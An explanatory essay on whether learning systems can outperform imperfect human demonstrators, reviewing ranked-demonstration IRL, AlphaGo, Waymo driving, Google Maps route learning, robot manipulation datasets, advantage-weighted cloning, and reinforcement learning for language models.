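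*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which creates the ranking itself. It clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone, and ranks noisier attempts lower. The rest of the method is the same as in T-REX. D-REX assumes the demonstrator is better than random and that more noise makes performance worse.

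Someone who turns left in B 60% of the time averages 6.8. Adding noise lowers this towards 6, the average for random turns, and makes left turns rarer. D-REX can infer from this that left is better, and a program that always turns left earns 10. But someone who turns right 90% of the time averages only 2.8, so adding noise raises their average towards 6. D-REX would still rank the noisier attempts as worse and learn to turn right.

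Brown, Goo and Niekum also prove that a program will beat the demonstrator if the demonstrator's shortfall from optimal behaviour is larger than the combined effect of errors in the inferred reward and in the program's attempt to maximise it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of up to 0.1 in each state's reward, the shortfall must exceed 2 for this guarantee to hold, even if the program maximises the inferred reward perfectly. A poor demonstrator is therefore easier to beat, provided the program can still infer an accurate reward from their behaviour.

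*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) questions whether adding noise steadily worsens performance in more complex tasks. It also criticises T-REX and D-REX for fixing the reward before reinforcement learning begins, because the program may then reach states the demonstrations never covered, where the reward is unreliable. Its method estimates differences in skill from a mixed set of demonstrations, without asking anyone to rank them.

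## Systems that copy people and then improve on them

Trained systems provide another kind of evidence on whether human demonstrations are optimal. Developers often train a program to copy people, then train it further on a measured goal such as winning or avoiding collisions. If the demonstrations had been optimal for that goal and the copy had been perfect, the extra training could not have helped. But a copy is rarely perfect, so the gain has two parts:

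$$V^{\text{new}}-V^{\text{copy}}=\big(V^{\text{demo}}-V^{\text{copy}}\big)+\big(V^{\text{new}}-V^{\text{demo}}\big)$$

The first part repairs errors in copying, and the second improves on the people themselves. Suppose the demonstrators always turn left in state B and earn 10, while the copy turns right one time in ten and averages 9.2. If further training raises that average to 9.8, the program has improved on the copy, even though the demonstrations were perfect. To show that the demonstrators fell short, a program has to beat them, not just its earlier imitation of them.

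### Go

The board game Go is the clearest case, because the goal is to win and the result of every game is known. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) describes how developers trained AlphaGo's neural networks on games by human experts and then on games the program played against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo became the first program to beat a Go world champion when it defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

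Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started it from random moves and trained it for three days on 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

That score overstates the effect of dropping the human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When its developers trained the old and new designs on the same games and ran each with AlphaGo Zero's search, the new design was more than a thousand points stronger on the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. For a fairer comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict moves in amateur human games. It predicted professional players' moves better than the self-taught network,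 but the self-taught network was beating it at Go within 24 hours of starting to train.

AlphaGo Master used much the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but was first trained on human data and used some hand-designed inputs. It won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. Strong professionals' moves were therefore well short of optimal for winning. Starting from human play may also have made AlphaGo Master weaker, although the hand-designed inputs could explain part of the difference.

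AlphaGo Zero still learned by a kind of copying. For each position, its training minimised

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the result of the game, $v$ is the predicted result, and $p_a$ is the network's probability for move $a$. The last term discourages large network weights. The middle term is the loss used in behavioural cloning, but $\pi_a$ comes from a search that simulates 1,600 continuations, guided by the network. The search usually picks stronger moves than the network would alone, so each round gives the network a better demonstrator to copy.

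### Driving

There is no equally simple measure of good driving. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined copying with a reward for safety. The researchers, mostly at the self-driving car company Waymo, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. They trained a program to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

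The second term is cloning, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The reward is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and the edge of the road, and becomes negative as it gets closer. The demonstrations largely determine what the program does in situations that are common in the data, but it has to rely more on the reward in rare ones.

The researchers used a separate model to pick out the segments most likely to lead to a collision or near miss. The table shows results for programs trained on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure is a segment in which the car hits something or leaves the road.

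| Method | Failures on the hardest 1% | Failures on the full test set | Distance covered, compared with the recorded driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the failure rate fell from 4.21% to 2.59%, which is the reported 38% reduction. Compared with plain cloning, the drop is 55%. On the full test set, the combined method did no better than imitation with practice in simulation, and it covered less distance. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the car much less safe.

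These results show that the copies were unsafe, but not that the drivers were. Lu and colleagues compare the program only with other programs, not with the drivers' failure rate. The reward helps partly because it still provides guidance when the car drifts into situations the drivers had avoided.

In a narrow sense, the drivers weren't optimal for this reward. A driver who passes a parked van with 60 centimetres to spare loses 0.4 at each step and gains nothing for getting past. But nobody would want drivers to maximise this reward, which covers only part of what people expect from a driver. The demonstrations supply the rest, and the program trained without them swerved more and accelerated abruptly.

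The simulation also makes the comparison less certain. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and don't react to the program's car. When the researchers examined 40 failures from each method, 15 of the combined method's failures were collisions in which another road user hit the car after it left the recorded path, compared with 6 for imitation with practice. Real drivers might have braked. But 7 of the combined method's failures came from straying into another lane, compared with none for imitation with practice, and the reward did not include traffic rules.

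### Route choice

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a well-known application of inverse reinforcement learning, uses a different measure of success. It infers travellers' preferences from their trips and reports a 16–24% improvement in "route quality". Rawat and Rust call it the largest published real-world application of the method. The training data covered 110 million trips, and the final model had 360 million reward parameters.

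Quality here means how often the suggested route exactly matches the one the traveller took. The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. It matched 42.8% of car trips worldwide, and the learned rewards raised this to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. The 24.1% gain is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, for which the researchers had data only in some regions.

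This measure can't show that the program chooses better routes than people do, because it would count a quicker and safer road as an error even if the traveller would have been glad to know about it. The trips also came from people who were using the app's navigation, so some of them were probably following its suggestions, and matching their routes partly means matching an earlier version of the same service.

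Much of the gain came from giving every road segment its own reward. In tests on nine cities, the hand-tuned baseline matched 42.7% of car trips. A simple reward based on features such as distance and road type matched 45.5%, separate rewards for segments raised this to 49.3%, and adding a neural network brought it to 50.3%. The assumed model of how people plan mattered much less. The best version assumed that travellers weigh all the alternatives over the next ten steps and follow the best route after that, but it was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than standard maximum entropy inference.

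Some of the learned rewards reflect map errors rather than people's preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Travellers knew they could use the road and did, so the program gave it a large positive reward. That reward is useful for suggesting routes because it cancels out the error, but it would mislead anyone who read it as a measure of what people enjoy.

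The researchers removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length. They acknowledge that some bad routes remained and that the model will have learned some rewards that do not reflect what users want. The filtering also relies on a judgement about which behaviour to treat as a mistake, since someone taking a long scenic drive may have been doing exactly what they wanted.

### Human and machine demonstrations for robots

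Kumar and colleagues' theory suggested that learning from rewards should be especially useful when demonstrators make mistakes. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, using demonstrations from people who remotely controlled simulated robot arms. The study and its data sets are known as robomimic. For each task, one experienced operator provided 200 demonstrations and six operators of varying skill provided another 300. For two tasks, the researchers also collected attempts by a reinforcement learning program at different stages of its training.

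They compared cloning with two offline reinforcement learning algorithms, CQL and BCQ. BCQ limits its choices to actions similar to those in the log. The only reward was for completing the task. The table gives the best success rate each method reached at any point in training.

| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | machine | 65% | 71% | 91% | 64% |
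| Move a can | machine | 65% | 69% | 75% | 1% |
| Move a can | one skilled person | 95% | 100% | 89% | 38% |
| Move a can | six people | 86% | 100% | 63% | 22% |
| Fit a nut on a rod | one skilled person | 79% | 84% | 50% | 5% |
| Fit a nut on a rod | six people | 53% | 78% | 14% | 1% |

BCQ did better than cloning on the machine's attempts and worse on the human demonstrations in the table. CQL did no better than cloning on either kind of data.

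The people were not close to optimal. On the nut task, cloning succeeded 59% of the time when it learned from 100 demonstrations by the two best operators, and 22% of the time when it learned from 100 by the two worst. There was plenty of room to improve on the demonstrations, but the algorithms failed to use the rewards to do it.

A further test showed this failure clearly. One operator recorded two attempts from each of 100 starting positions, putting the can in the bin in one and throwing it outside the bin in the other. Although the rewards distinguished the two, BCQ succeeded only 45% of the time and CQL 6%, while cloning, which didn't use the rewards, succeeded 64% of the time.

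Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that human demonstrations are harder to learn from because people act on their earlier decisions as well as what is in front of them. An operator who has decided to approach the nut from the left will keep doing so, while another in the same position goes right. If the state leaves out the earlier decision, the same situation seems to lead to different actions for no reason. This violates the Markov assumption that Q-learning relies on. Cloning with memory uses the recent history, so it can continue the approach it has started.

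Memory also made poor demonstrations more useful. When the researchers added the worst operators' 100 nut-task demonstrations to the best operators' 100, the success rate of plain cloning fell from 59% to 47%, but that of cloning with memory rose from 66% to 73%. The worst operators' demonstrations still included situations and movements that the robot could learn from.

Researchers have continued to develop offline reinforcement learning for such data. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), for example, includes tests on 900 of the six operators' demonstrations.

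### Weighting and relabelling human actions

Recent robot systems often keep cloning's simple training method but change how much each action counts. They first estimate an action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the state's average value. If people in state B turn left a quarter of the time, the average is 4, so left has an advantage of 6 and right has an advantage of −2. One option is to weight each recorded action by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where a smaller $\beta$ makes the advantage $A$ count more. With $\beta=4$, a left turn gets a weight of 4.5 and a right turn 0.6, so the weighted clone turns left 71% of the time instead of 25%.

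Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, use labels instead of weights in *π\*0.6*. Their system is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. During training, each action comes with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold. The network learns to imitate both kinds, and in use it always receives the positive label. In state B with a threshold of 0, every left turn would be positive and every right turn negative, so asking for positive actions would produce only left turns. Bad demonstrations still help the network learn how the robot moves, whereas weighting largely discards them.

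The advantage comes from a second network, which predicts how many steps remain in the task. Each step carries a penalty of 1 and a failed attempt carries a large extra penalty, so an action is good if it brings success closer than expected. This network estimates values under the behaviour in the data, not under the best policy. As the two-step problem showed, a single round of improvement based on such values can miss a good action whose benefits depend on better choices later. The system can partly overcome this by repeating the process with new data from the improved robot.

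Amin and colleagues first trained the system on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations with these labels, then on demonstrations of each task. The robot then practised by itself, though a person sometimes stepped in to correct it, and people judged whether each attempt succeeded. When folding varied laundry and making espresso, the final system completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as it had before practice, and failed about half as often.

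Most of this gain came after the robot had added its own attempts to the data, so it can't be credited to relabelling human actions. The closest test of relabelling alone is the comparison before practice, where systems that had seen advantage labels in their first stage of training did better than those trained by ordinary cloning throughout. The practice results are stronger evidence that the human demonstrations could be improved on. In one test with no human corrections, two rounds of practice, each with 300 attempts shared among four robots, raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50%.

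Even this system assumes that some human behaviour is good. Amin and colleagues labelled every action in the demonstrations for each specific task as positive, because this worked slightly better. They did the same for every human correction, which they say is reasonable if experts always correct the robot well. But they write that even expert operators can't guarantee consistent quality when they intervene, and that corrections do little for subtler aspects of behaviour such as speed. They therefore use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and let the robot learn the fine details through practice.

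Several methods handle mixed data more selectively. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) addresses attempts in which a person takes over. If a robot is about to drop a cup and a person saves it, the attempt ends in success, and a simple method might credit the robot's mistake. The paper's method uses the outcome to judge only the robot's own actions, and imitates the person's correction separately. It also estimates success and speed separately, since only successful attempts show how quickly a task can be done. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) likewise gives individual actions different weights in a mix of demonstrations, successes and failures.

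*AWLS* (2026) tests whether the advantage estimates matter or whether any extra training would work as well. On four tasks, cloning had a success rate of 55.2%. Further training left success near that level when all weights were equal, or when they were shuffled so that they no longer matched the right actions. Keeping only the better half of the demonstrations helped, but weighting all of them by advantage did best, at 62.2%. Judging which demonstrations were better therefore improved the result, and discarding the rest lost something useful.

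### Language models as clones

A language model is a network that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers commonly turn one into an assistant by fine-tuning it on questions paired with answers that people wrote. This is behavioural cloning, where the state is the question plus the answer so far, the action is the next token, and training raises the probability of the token the person chose.

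The same training can also be read as inverse reinforcement learning. The network gives each possible token a score and makes a softmax choice between them with a noise level of 1, so the scores can serve as Q-values. Writing a token always leads to the same next state, namely the old text with that token added. Without discounting, the implied reward of a token is therefore its score minus the soft value of the longer text. When these rewards are added up over a whole answer, the values in between cancel, leaving

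$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)=\log\pi(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})+V(\text{question})$$

if a finished answer has no further value. The second term is the same for every answer to a question, so the answer with the highest inferred reward is simply the one that people are most likely to write.

Suppose 60 of 100 people give the same wrong answer to a puzzle and the other 40 give the right one. Inverse reinforcement learning then assigns the wrong answer a higher reward, by $\log(60/40)\approx0.41$, because the only evidence is how often people wrote each answer. A clone answers correctly 40% of the time, and a program that maximises the inferred reward never does.

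People can often recognise a better answer than the one they would write. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used this in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They fine-tuned a model on answers written by contractors, then had people rank several of the model's answers and used reinforcement learning to make highly ranked answers more likely. People preferred the resulting answers to those of the model trained only on the written answers. Since the added signal was still human judgement, the gain shows that the written demonstrations, or the model's copies of them, fell short of what people preferred.

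### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming without human help. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The starting model had learned only to predict text. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also learned to write out much longer reasoning and go back over its steps.

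The starting model imitated all kinds of text, not just the work of good mathematicians, so the gain doesn't measure how far expert solutions are from optimal. Published solutions also usually leave out the false starts that led to them, so a model that copies them gets little practice at finding solutions.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of training more directly. In one task, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Both methods began with the same model, which solved 11.5% of the changed problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 15.0%, while further fine-tuning on worked answers lowered it to 3.4%. The worked answers were correct, so the failure came not from bad demonstrations but from copying, which had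 taught the model what to write under the old rule.

A model can also improve through reinforcement learning without finding anything that was absent from the text it copied. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained this way could solve problems that their starting models could not. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up when given many attempts, and often solved more problems in total. In those models, reinforcement learning had mostly made good answers more frequent. Similarly, an offline learner given a log in which 10% of people turn left, the better action, can use the reward to identify that action because it is already in the data.

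### Demonstrations without a checker

No program can check whether a poem is good or advice is wise. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), Cai and Provilkov train a model to reason using only expert answers. A second model, the critic, compares an expert's answer with the first model's and tries to identify the expert's. The first model earns a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. This extends the classifier used in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and it lets the model develop its own reasoning even though the demonstrations contain only finished answers. The method did better than other approaches that use no checking program on tasks including mathematics problems and poetry.

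*R³* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots. One model looks at the scene, reasons in words and gives a short instruction, such as "move the red block left", which a separate controller carries out. A judge model rewards the reasoner when its instruction means the same as the expert's and its reasoning explains why that instruction makes sense. The expert instructions came from recordings of people controlling the robot in a grocery-packing task, and from another AI model in a block-arranging task. On both tasks, training with reasoning did better than imitating the instructions alone.

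Reinforcement learning improved on cloning here even though it rewarded agreement with the demonstrator. That improvement can't be evidence that the demonstrations were poor, because the method treats every expert instruction as correct. However, the AI expert succeeded in only 51.0% and 57.6% of attempts on two representative block tasks, and rewarding a reasoner for agreeing with it does not directly discourage the reasoner from repeating its mistakes.

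*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* offers a way to relax the assumption that demonstrations are optimal. It also applies the method to fine-tuning a language model, using declared limits on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal behaviour, and reports better results than the baselines. As with the simpler problems, someone still has to supply accurate limits.

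### Gains on an incomplete measure

Outside games, a higher score shows that the demonstrations were suboptimal only on what the score measures. People may have accepted a lower score for the sake of something else, like the tennis professionals who seem to value winning a long rally. If turning left in B finishes a job in half the time but makes a noise that wakes the neighbours, a program rewarded for speed will outscore everyone who turns right, but its score won't show that they were avoiding the noise.

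The choice of measure can also change what a system learns. In one test of π*0.6, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up. The robot often failed this test at first, but after two rounds of 600 attempts it succeeded 97% of the time. It could learn to place the collar this way because the researchers had included the collar's position in the definition of success. Someone who cared about creases or wear on the fabric would have needed to add those too.

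DeepSeek encountered the problem with R1-Zero, which it rewarded for correct answers and a required format. The model's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages. People normally write out a solution in one language, but R1-Zero got no reward for doing so. For the next version, DeepSeek began by fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered accuracy, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the more readable result.
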